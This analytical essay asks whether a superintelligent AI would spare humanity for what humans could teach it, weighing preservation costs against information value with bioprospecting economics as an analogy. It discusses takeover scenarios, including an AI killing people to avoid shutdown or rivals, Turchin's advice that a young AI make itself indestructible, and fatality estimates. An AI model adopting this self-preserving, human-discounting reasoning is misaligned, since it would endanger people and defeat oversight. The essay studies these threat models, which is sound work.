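Musk made a simple version of the argument when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Musk wanted a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He thought it would favour humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming in a morality, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

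Musk developed the argument in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. He argued that eliminating humans would yield only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and that the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity", including how people might evolve. He did not claim that any of this was certain. He accepted that an AI might not keep to its mission, but thought it was better to try to give it that mission than not to. He also doubted that people could stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are.

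This argument rightly compares what the AI would gain from the last few resources with what it would lose by taking them. An AI that already has a trillion identical robots would learn very little from another million. Musk also wants the AI to watch what people do next, so a copy of today's archives would not be enough.

Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that scope matters as well as scale, and that many copies of the same robot add little, whereas humans are something different. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties of robot and leave people on Earth alongside them. Musk returned to the question of control and never explained why varied robots would not make humans redundant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point as Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast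 With Elon Musk*, arguing that if the trouble with robots is that they are all alike, the AI can make them different.

Patel also observed that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. But people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and curiosity alone would not lead an AI to care about humans. A reserve for humans would also save only a small part of humanity.

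In later statements in 2026, Musk put more weight on other reasons. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that in July he told *The Economist* that superintelligent AI was inevitable and that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) covers an interview with *Tablet* magazine from around the start of December, in which he suggested that humans could serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence and said he wanted to build American values such as freedom of thought into AI. An AI that valued human freedom might well spare people, but because of that value rather than because they were informative.

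### Why a curious AI might not want humans as they are

Replying to Musk's 2023 proposal, Alexander's essay notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on, just as scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then gone back to less pleasant experiments. Alexander expects that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run mostly crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

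This seems a more natural plan for a curious agent than leaving civilisation undisturbed, though it assumes that crude simulations would answer most of the AI's questions. They would show how often something happens, but not what these particular people will do next, which is Musk's question. The AI would leave civilisation undisturbed to find that out only if it cared about the answer for its own sake, and more than about anything else it could study with the same resources.

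Alexander also worries about how an AI would interpret "curiosity". Today's developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would produce that behaviour during training. An AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. At first it would explore jungles and icy moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easier to know completely. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

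The formal designs avoid this problem. Suppose an agent is uncertain about 100 bits of humanity's future. If it loses a point for every bit it doesn't know, it can end the loss by killing everyone, but if it gains a point for every bit it learns, it does better to watch. Schmidhuber's agent and the information seeker both gain points by learning. They would also have no reason to replace people with random noise, as Alexander worries a curious AI might, because they gain no points from noise. But a developer would have to get exactly this goal into the AI, and Alexander doubts that anyone yet knows how.

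Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even the right kind of curiosity would not save people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that cares about symmetry. It could get more symmetry by replacing people, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. It could rearrange people's atoms into more symmetrical objects, or build factories that made such objects faster than people do. Even if its idea of symmetry favoured human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and keep the copies wherever storage took the fewest resources.

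Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to truth and curiosity, and name Schmidhuber and Musk's xAI as examples of the mistake. They say Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because humans are good at simplifying. But in his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber predicts that humans won't play a significant role as intelligence spreads through the cosmos. The objection to Musk's view is strong. Whatever definite measure of learning an AI tried to maximize, it would keep present-day humans living as they please only if that were the best use of their matter by that measure, and there is no reason to expect that.

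In *Godseed: Benevolent or Malevolent?* (2014), Eray Özkural raises this objection even though he dismisses the fear that a badly programmed AI will wipe out humanity as scientifically implausible. He concludes that the curiosity of an AI whose only goal is to maximise wisdom would have little to do with benevolence. Such an AI might torture people to measure how much pain they can bear. Depending on how its goal is defined mathematically, it might also consume whole star systems and store them as data. He suggests giving an AI several goals that balance one another, such as learning about the world and preserving as much life as possible.

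### Whether a taste for variety would help

Musk's remark about scope suggests an answer to the symmetry objection. An AI that wants as much symmetry as possible should make everything out of the single most symmetrical arrangement, so humans would survive only if they were that arrangement. But if the AI wants variety, it should make many different things, and humans would survive if they added something the other things didn't.

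A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the AI divides its matter among many kinds of mind. If it gives an amount *m* to one kind, it learns *a* × √*m* from it, where *a* measures how instructive that kind is. The square root means that each extra unit of matter given to the same kind teaches the AI less. The AI learns most when it gives each kind a share proportional to *a*². Suppose the kinds are humans and 999 others that the AI has designed, each ten times as instructive as humans. It then gives humans about one part in 100,000 of its matter. If returns did not diminish, it would give them nothing. A preference for variety can therefore save some humans even if they are the least instructive minds available.

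But the result is fragile. The model lets the AI begin learning from humans with the first gram of matter it gives them, whereas real people need a habitat before they can live. If setting up a habitat used more than about one part in 100,000 of the AI's matter, the AI would learn more by leaving humans out. The humans' share also shrinks as the AI thinks of more alternatives, and would be about one part in ten million with 99,900 designed kinds instead of 999.

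Another assumption of the model is that nothing else could teach the AI what humans teach it. Engineered people, simulations, or human descendants bred by the AI for originality might teach it the same things and more. The AI's measure of variety would protect humans in particular only if it counted them as different from all of these.

Musk's point about identical robots applies to people too. Eight billion humans share most of their genes and much of their psychology. In the earlier calculation, observing 10,000 people was enough to estimate a proportion to within about half a percentage point. An AI that finds the billionth robot dull would probably find the billionth human dull too. Its taste for variety would give it a reason to keep only a sample of people, chosen to differ as much as possible.

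It would also want variety in how those people lived. It would learn more about people if it saw them in famine, captivity and the pain experiments Özkural imagines, as well as in freedom and comfort.

A designer could try to fix the goal by counting only the variety that free and healthy humans produce. The AI would then have a reason to keep them free and healthy, but only because the designer had written concern for their welfare into its definition of what is interesting. Musk seems to want a similar extra concern. In the February interview, he said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. If Grok obeyed, it would not need to find people interesting.

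## What keeping humans would cost

Whether an AI wants knowledge as a means or for its own sake, it has to weigh what it would learn from humans against what it would give up to keep them. Keeping them would use matter and energy, which are fairly easy to estimate. It would also take time and create risk, which are harder to estimate and probably matter more.

### Energy and matter

Yudkowsky and Soares work out the energy in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so their share is

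(8 × 10^11) / (3.8 × 10^26) ≈ 2 × 10^−15

This figure counts only the energy in people's food. If crops turned 1 per cent of the light they received into food, growing that food would take a hundred times as much energy, or 2 × 10^−13 of the Sun's output.

Leaving the Earth in sunlight uses far more. The planet blocks a disc of radius *r* = 6,400 kilometres at a distance *d* = 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts

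π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

of the light, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

People could also live in space habitats, which Turchin estimates would need at least 10 tonnes of material per person. He assumes the AI would use a fifth as much material per person as the International Space Station, which by his figures uses 50 tonnes. Eight billion people would then need 80 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 6 × 10^21 tonnes and makes up about half of the easily reached solid matter in the inner solar system, so the habitats would take about 7 × 10^−12 of that matter, which he rounds to 10^−11. He calls this the price of humans' atoms, but the figure is for their housing. Their bodies weigh only about half a billion tonnes, which is why Musk could say that eliminating people would yield so few extra robots.

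| What the AI keeps | What it uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A record | A few milligrams | Under 10^−30 of the easily reached solid matter |
| 10,000 people in a habitat | 100,000 tonnes | About 10^−17 of the same matter |
| Eight billion people in habitats | 80 billion tonnes | About 10^−11 of the same matter |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output |
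| Sunlight on Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output |
| The planet itself | 6 × 10^21 tonnes | About half of the easily reached solid matter |

The planet is by far the largest thing an AI would give up to keep humans. Turchin warns that an AI in a hurry to build solar collectors would want the Earth's material, but the Earth's gravity makes it a poor place to mine. Pulling the planet apart would take at least 2.2 × 10^32 joules, about a week of the Sun's output. Mercury would take about 80 minutes of that output. If the AI settled a galaxy of 100 billion similar systems, sparing the Earth would mean giving up only about 5 × 10^−12 of the solid matter there.

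### Leaving the Earth its light

An advanced AI might surround the Sun with a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors that catches nearly all of its light. Only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, but a gap left for the Earth would have to let through much more than that, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth and light reaches the Earth from the whole of its disc. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, people would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across to see the whole Sun. It would let through 1.4 × 10^−5 of the Sun's light, or 30,000 times as much as reaches the Earth. The AI could catch most of the excess with more collectors farther out.

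Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the gap would also have to follow the Earth, although collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth. At Mercury's distance they would complete an orbit every 88 days, so a simple hole in the swarm would drift out of line with the Earth within hours. The AI might instead turn each collector edge-on as it passed between the Sun and the Earth.

A swarm that used all the Sun's energy would also have to give it off again, mostly as infrared radiation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* notes that the Earth would by default receive about as much power from this infrared as from sunlight. A planet's temperature in kelvin rises roughly with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling the power would raise the Earth's temperature by about 19 per cent, from 255 to 303 kelvin, not counting the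 greenhouse effect. Few people would survive 48 degrees of warming. The AI could aim the waste heat elsewhere or put a shield in front of the Earth, but it would have to do so deliberately and continuously.

### The cost of delay

For a patient AI that can spread beyond the solar system, the largest of these costs is probably time. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The farthest ones that a probe launched today could reach, even at the speed of light, are about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about

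3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

of everything the AI could ever have reached. A month's delay loses 1.5 × 10^−11.

Keeping the Earth habitable would somewhat delay the AI's growth, because its industry would start on Earth and produce heat. By the fourth-root rule, heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by a little over half a degree. Producing that much heat would take about 60 times the energy humanity uses now. If the AI's industry started at humanity's present scale and doubled every month, it would reach this level in about six months. The AI would then have to move its growth into space, or move people into shelters and let the planet heat up. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an indifferent AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers.

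Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects preserving the Earth to take more resources than sheltering people, but less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth.

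The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached similar figures in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. By the calculation above, a billionth corresponds to a delay of about five and a half years, and a trillionth to about two days. A month is within that range. These are guesses about an industry that nobody has seen, but the loss would be small even if the delay were ten times as long.

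Soares also recalls in his post, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held for the Earth's whole surface, the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would be useful fuel only to an AI that had not yet built much in space.

### The risk of a rival

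Soares gives another reason a superintelligence might kill humans, besides using their atoms. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever they built next, or to monitor clever opponents who were trying to evade it.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that policing would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with the person's body, and they could also run the habitat. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

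Even a tiny chance of a rival would matter to an AI with so much to lose. If the survivors had a one in a billion chance of building a rival that took half of everything, the AI's expected loss would be 5 × 10^−10 of the total, about as much as it would lose from a delay of almost three years. To bring the expected loss below that of a month's delay, the AI would have to reduce the chance to less than about three in 100 billion. That might be possible if people had no chip factories and the AI watched every computer they used, but this control would make them less useful as evidence about free civilisations.

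### Why the early period is the most dangerous

Most of these demands would take a smaller share of the AI's resources as it grew. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so an AI with that much power would have to give up 4 per cent of it to supply the energy in everyone's food. The share would be about five millionths if the AI used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 2 × 10^−15 if it used the Sun's whole output, and 2 × 10^−26 if it used the output of 100 billion such stars. Human bodies would also be more valuable to a young AI. Turchin notes that they contain carbon that it could use as fuel or to build tiny machines.

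The danger from humans would change even more. At first, people might be able to switch the AI off, and Turchin estimates that this would be a billion times worse for it than going without their atoms. That is plausible for a patient AI. A 1 per cent chance of being shut down would mean losing, on average, 1 per cent of everything it might have had, almost 700 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Once no human weapon could harm it, this reason for killing people would largely disappear.

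Turchin therefore advises a young AI to make itself indestructible instead of attacking, because attempted mass killing would provoke resistance and make a shutdown more likely. But the AI might face resistance anyway. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. They would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated to end the threat, so Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die if an AI took over. Greenblatt puts the figure at about 50 per cent, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, but he also thinks that weaker AIs are likely to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to take power securely without killing them.

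This weakens the argument from information, because living people are most useful as a source before the AI has scanned their brains and tested its models of them, which is also when they are most dangerous and take the most resources to keep. Later, keeping them takes almost no resources, but by then the AI may have little left to learn from them. Even if Turchin is right that humans will always be worth more to an AI than their atoms, a weak AI could still kill them to avoid being switched off.

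### When the cost is not small

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI with a small reason to keep humans might still let them die.

An impatient AI would lose more from a delay. If it values a result 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.4 per cent of the total value it could get, nearly 300 million times what a patient AI would lose. Even at a discount rate of about 0.001 per cent a year, it would lose about one part in a million. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make the AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

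Keeping humans could also put an AI at a disadvantage in a race with another AI it cannot coordinate with. Suppose two AIs start equal and double their industry every month, and each ends up with a share of the universe proportional to its size. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, the other becomes twice as big. The share of the AI that paused falls from a half to a third, even though the two together have lost almost nothing. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doubts that such races would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

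An AI might also never get round to keeping humans. Human organisations are very bad at pursuing small goals that take few resources but are unrelated to their other work. Greenblatt thinks an AI could fail in the same way but probably wouldn't, since one that was rebuilding the solar system might be better able to handle small extra tasks. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep people and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that such a reason exists and is sufficient. But the reasons he has in mind are kindness and payment from others who care about humans, so the 70 per cent is not an estimate of how likely information is to save people.

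### Would an AI pay a negligible cost?

The AI may not keep humans even if doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77 of Arnault's $170 billion, but Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. He could make only about two billion such gifts before he ran out of money, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a pile of forty-one stones, which almost anyone could keep at home but hardly anyone does.

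Commenters on the forum version of the essay dispute the analogy. One points out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another suggests that humans are more like the founder of a small company that earned $77 a year before Arnault took it over and made it enormous, and who now asks to keep receiving the $77. That request is more sympathetic because people would be asking to keep something they already have, but the AI in question has no concern for others and so would feel no sympathy. A commenter on the other side replies that nothing makes humans special among the species and other causes an AI could support.

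Christiano objects that if killing humans gains the AI so little, even a very weak preference about them, for or against, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well. He thinks that most minds have messy preferences and that nobody can be confident an AI would lack even such a weak preference for keeping humans. But it might also have a weak preference for doing something else with the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

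In an exchange collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, Soares argues that an agent can easily decline to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if a slightly better option is available. He says he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared a little about humans might similarly prefer to change them into something else.

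Much of this dispute is about whether an AI would be wholly indifferent to humans, which Christiano doubts and Soares's post assumes. If it is, then Yudkowsky is right that an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible loses by giving up any resources, however few, unless it gets something in return. Even a small share of all resources can be a vast amount. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the AI would lose roughly 30 billion stars by delaying a month.

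An AI that is indifferent to people could still have a use for them. Shulman objected that Soares's argument left out the value humans might have for trade and science. If people can teach the AI something useful, it gets something in return for keeping them.

### How much the information must be worth

Information can be worth 30 billion stars because the AI could apply it everywhere. Suppose there is a probability *q* that studying humans will teach the AI something it could not learn otherwise, and that this would increase everything it achieves by a fraction *g*. If keeping humans costs a share *c* of everything, including the risk of a rival, the AI gains by keeping them when

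*q* × *g* > *c*

If the only loss is a month's delay, *c* is 1.5 × 10^−11. A one in a million chance of an improvement of one part in 50,000 would be enough to outweigh this, since the expected gain is 2 × 10^−11. A slightly better space probe or policy for dealing with alien AIs might be such an improvement. For the impatient AI that loses 0.4 per cent by waiting a month, the same expected gain would be about 200 million times too small.

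The value of *g* depends on what else the AI could learn from. If it could learn the same thing from a record, a simulation or its own experiment, living humans would add nothing, so *g* would be zero and the AI would not use even 800 gigawatts to keep them.

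## How economists have valued species as sources of information

In the 1990s economists studied a similar question about wild plants and animals. Living things make a great variety of chemicals, some of which have led to important medicines, such as the leukaemia drugs from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar. Most species were untested, so an extinction might destroy the only source of a future drug. Conservationists hoped this would give drug companies a reason to pay to protect rainforests. The economists wanted to know how much a company would lose if it had one species fewer for *bioprospecting*, the search for useful products in wild species.

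### What one more species is worth

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid's *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (1996) models a company's search for a single drug. The company tests species one at a time, and each test costs *c*. Every species has the same independent chance *p* of containing a suitable compound. The first success brings a payoff *R* and ends the search, because discovering the same drug again would add no value.

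Suppose there are *n* species and someone offers the company one more. Testing it would bring in *pR* − *c* on average, but the company will test it only if all the others have failed, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For each search, the extra species is therefore worth

(*pR* − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the inputs to the original calculation. There were 250,000 plant species, each with a 0.000012 chance (about 1 in 83,000) of yielding a drug. A success paid $450 million and a test cost $3,600. The expected payoff from testing one species is therefore $5,400, or $1,800 after the cost of the test. An extra species matters only if the other 250,000 all fail, which has a chance of about 5 per cent, so it is worth about $90 per search. The industry starts 10.52 searches a year, enough to find ten drugs. At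 a discount rate of 10 per cent, an endless yearly income is worth ten times one year's amount, which brings the total to about $9,430 per species.

This is close to the most that any value of *p* could give. Costello and Ward point out that Simpson and colleagues chose *p* to make the answer as large as possible. The next table varies *p* and leaves the other inputs alone:

| Chance that a species succeeds | Expected successes among 250,000 species | Value of one more species |
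|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | 2 | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | $7,770 |
| 1 in 83,000 | 3 | $9,430 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 | $3,830 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 | $69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | Less than a cent |

If a species has a 1 in 125,000 chance of containing the drug a company wants, testing it costs as much as it brings in on average. A higher chance makes an extra species more likely to contain the drug, but it also makes the company more likely to find the drug in another species and not need the extra one. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* gives the example of caffeine, which is found in both coffee and tea. A company looking for it could lose either plant and still find it in the other. If a compound is so rare that no two species are likely to share it, any given species probably lacks it.

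The collection as a whole is still valuable. With the original inputs, the right to search all 250,000 species is worth about $15 billion, or $60,000 per species on average, more than six times what one extra species is worth. If the chance of success were 1 in 10,000, the collection would be worth about $44 billion and the average species $174,000, but one more species would be worth less than a cent to the company. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this to the old puzzle of why diamonds cost more than water. Water is essential, but it is so plentiful that one more litre adds little value.

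Several earlier studies valued a species by multiplying its chance of yielding a drug by the average value of a drug, which ignores competition between drugs from different species. The search model makes the opposite simplification by treating two drugs for the same condition as perfect substitutes. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, allowed drugs to be imperfect substitutes and counted the benefit to patients as well as company profits. They still found that a catastrophic decline in biodiversity would reduce these benefits and profits by a negligible amount compared with the value of world production.

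Simpson and colleagues applied the result to land using the biologists' rule that species numbers grow more slowly than habitat area. In western Ecuador, the richest place in their data, an extra hectare would support about 0.002 extra species. At $9,430 per species, that is worth about $21, far too little to stop a farmer from clearing the land.

### Knowing where to look

Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches in random order. Oil companies don't drill at random, and library users consult the catalogue instead of opening every book. Biologists also have clues about where to look. Plants can't escape the animals that eat them, so many defend themselves with chemicals. Frogs have no shell, and many secrete toxins instead. Researchers screened the venom of only 70 snake species to find one drug that prevents blood clots, and regulators approved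 it for human trials.

A company with clues tests its most promising leads first. Those leads are valuable partly because they save it from searching through poor ones. Suppose one lead has a chance *p*₁ of success, and there is an unlimited supply of ordinary leads with a smaller chance *p*. Finding the drug among the ordinary leads takes 1/*p* tests on average, which cost *c*/*p*. Trying the promising lead first costs *c* and has a chance *p*₁ of saving all of that. Rausser and Small's formula for the value of a lead then reduces to

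(*p*₁/*p* − 1) × *c*

A lead fifty times as promising as the rest is therefore worth the cost of 49 tests.

The payoff *R* does not appear in this formula because the company will find the drug sooner or later, as long as the ordinary leads are worth testing at all. If the drug became ten times as profitable, the search would be worth much more, but the promising lead would still be worth the cost of 49 tests. Cheaper testing would make the lead worth less, because the lead would save the company less money.

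Rausser and Small then used this idea to estimate the value of land. They treated sites of 1,000 hectares as the leads and assumed that a site's chance of success was proportional to its density of plant species found nowhere else. Their best site, again in western Ecuador, was worth $9,177 a hectare, more than 400 times the earlier estimate. They meant this to illustrate the possible effect of information and did not claim that species density was a good guide to new drugs.

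Costello and Ward checked how much of the increase came from better searching. They ran the same model with the sites in random order, and western Ecuador was still worth $8,836 a hectare. Even when they tested the worst sites first, it was worth $8,455. They traced most of the gap to other differences between the two calculations:

| Change from the 1996 calculation | Multiplies the value by |
|---|---|
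| Counting only the 39,605 species inside the richest regions as alternatives | 12.5 |
| Letting species increase in proportion to area | 4 |
| Running 26 searches a year instead of 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowering the cost of a test from $3,600 to $914 per species | 2.5 |
| A small error in discounting | 1.1 |
| Letting sites differ in quality | 1.2 |
| Testing the best sites first | 1.04 |

The largest change removed more than 200,000 potential substitutes. Much of the disagreement about the value of information was therefore a disagreement about redundancy.

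Costello and Ward next collected published estimates of every input. A typical estimate of a plant's chance of leading to a drug was 1 in 10,000, and testing a species in bulk cost between $4,000 and $18,000. The richest land was worth an average of $1.23 a hectare across the plausible combinations of inputs, and $300 a hectare under the most favourable one. When they let species differ in promise and had the company test the most promising first, the average rose to $14. Directed search therefore made a considerable difference with these inputs, as Rausser and Small had argued it could, but the value was still too small to protect much forest.

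They also calculated that if a mass extinction left only 62,500 plant species, the average value of the richest land would rise to $700 a hectare. It would rise because there would be far fewer alternatives to each remaining species, even though each would be no more likely than before to contain a drug.

Companies behaved roughly as you would expect from the low estimates. Simpson recounts in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* that the drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute a million dollars in advance for access to its collections. The Costa Rican institute's director speculated that bioprospecting would soon earn the country more than the $300 million a year it made from coffee, but it never earned more than a tiny fraction of that. Merck ended the agreement and in 2011 gave its collections away. Companies also faced bitter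 disputes over who owned the species, so this isn't a clean test of the model. But Simpson adds that chemists keep finding synthetic substitutes for natural compounds, which makes wild sources even less valuable.

### Noah's Ark and the overlapping libraries

The search model treats all species as equally different from one another. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, asked which species to save when some are much more alike than others and there isn't enough money to save them all. Noah has an ark of limited size and wants a simple rule for deciding who boards. Weitzman's rule ranks each species by

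(*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

*D* is the species' distinctiveness, and *U* is its direct utility, meaning its value apart from adding to diversity. Δ*P* is how much a place on the ark would raise its chance of survival, and *C* is the cost of that place. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) gives the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats as examples of direct utility. Weitzman's earlier *What to Preserve* makes the same distinction with the whooping crane. People who want to save the crane because it is majestic are not valuing its contribution to diversity, which depends only on how much it differs from other species.

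Weitzman compares species to libraries and their genes to books. Many libraries hold copies of the same books, so when one burns down, the world loses only the books that no surviving library has. Suppose two large libraries have 100 books each, of which they share 90, and a small library has 30 books found nowhere else. If the other libraries survive, a fire in a large one destroys 10 unique books and a fire in the small one destroys 30, so the small library is more distinctive despite having fewer books.

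A library's distinctiveness also depends on how likely similar libraries are to survive. If one large library has a 50 per cent chance of burning down, the other's distinctiveness rises to 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. That exceeds the small library's 30, but the small library may still deserve to be saved first. Suppose protection would raise either library's chance of survival by 0.4, and the large one costs four times as much to protect. If neither has any direct utility, the small library scores 30 × 0.4 / 1 = 12 and the large one scores 55 × 0.4 / 4 = 5.5.

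Sayre (2017), in *The Alexandrian Library of Life*, objects to comparing species with printed books and suggests that they may be more like the manuscripts in the ancient library of Alexandria. If a species were like a printed book, one specimen could stand for all of it. But scribes copied manuscripts by hand, so no two were quite the same, and a collector who kept only one copy would lose whatever was unique to the others. The size of that loss depends on how much the copies differ and whether anyone will ever need the differences.

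Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, compared a simple ranking rule of this type with actual decisions about endangered species in the United States. They concluded that the central problem is that people have not clearly decided what they want to preserve. A paperclip maker would know its final goal, but it would still have to estimate which books might help it make paperclips.

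### Humans as the only known technological species

These economists were not writing about superintelligence, and they neither applied their models to humans nor tested whether the models would fit. But the models suit an indifferent AI quite well, because they assume a drug company that cares about species only for what it could learn from them.

Under these models, humanity looks valuable at first. No other known species has built telescopes, computers or an AI, so an AI studying technological civilisations would have no other natural source to examine. In the search formula, *n* would be zero, and the value of a search would be the full *pR* − *c*. With the 1996 inputs, a species with no alternatives would be worth $1,800 per search instead of $90. Resources for the Future says that there is no substitute for biodiversity as a whole, and the same might be true of humanity. But a single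 person is more like the marginal species, because billions of other people are partial substitutes.

How distinctive humans are depends on what information the AI wants. By ancestry, humans are not very distinctive. Their last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived roughly six million years ago, whereas the tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, separated from its closest living relatives about 250 million years ago. An AI that wanted unusual genes might save the tuatara before humans. Humans stand out for their languages, institutions and technology, so the case for keeping them is strongest if the AI wants to understand those.

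Humanity starts out as the only source, though the AI could also create substitutes for it. Noah could not make new species and Merck could not make a second rainforest, but a superintelligence could simulate civilisations or engineer species that built their own. Suppose each artificial civilisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the AI an answer it would otherwise need humans for. The chance that the AI still lacks the answer is 37 per cent after 100 civilisations and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

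Rausser and Small's formula makes this problem worse. If a patient AI would eventually find a small improvement in its knowledge without humans, they are worth only the resources they save it in finding that improvement, even though the improvement itself could be worth billions of stars. By the highest of Bostrom's estimates, simulating all of human history would take 10^36 operations, which recent chips could perform with about a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. Even if real humans were a million times as likely to provide the answer as one simulated history, they would be worth only about 22 minutes of one star's output, whereas a month's delay would, by the earlier estimate, lose the AI about 30 billion stars.

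That comparison assumes that Bostrom's estimate is high enough and simulated humans are faithful enough for at least some runs to succeed. It also assumes that the runs fail independently. A flaw in the AI's model of human nature would affect every run, so real humans would be the only source and the size of the payoff would matter again.

A small chance of such a flaw could be enough to save people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that humans could teach the AI something that would improve everything it achieves by one part in 50,000, and a 1 in 10 chance that no simulation or other source could teach it the same thing. The expected gain from keeping humans is then

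0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.00002 = 2 × 10^−11

This is slightly more than the 1.5 × 10^−11 that a patient AI would lose through a month's delay. If further testing convinced the AI that the chance of a shared flaw was only 1 in 20, the gain would halve and no longer make up for the loss.

### Where the analogy fails

The bioprospecting models assume that when a species disappears, whatever people could have learned from it disappears too. That was reasonable for 250,000 plants whose chemistry nobody had examined, but technology has been making it less reasonable, even for plants. Gollin notes in *Conserving genetic resources for agriculture* that new methods have changed what people can collect, conserve and use, and argues that simple theoretical models give relatively little guidance on running a gene bank. A superintelligence could go much further. Before it harmed anyone, it could record genomes,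 copy archives and perhaps record whole brains.

The AI could record the information humans hold before it destroyed them. The record would then be a separate candidate for a place on Weitzman's ark, and it would take up so little room that it would rank far above any living person. With the record saved, *D* for living people would include only the information it had missed. For an AI indifferent to humans, *U* would be zero unless it had some other use for them. Even if Δ*P* were close to 1, because humans would certainly die without a place, multiplying it by a tiny *D* could still give them a low rank.

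The models also leave out new information, which strengthens the case for keeping living people. A plant species changes so slowly that a company can treat it as a library with a fixed collection, but people keep adding new books to theirs. A new book adds to *D* only if the AI can use it and its other libraries, including the simulated ones, would not have produced it.

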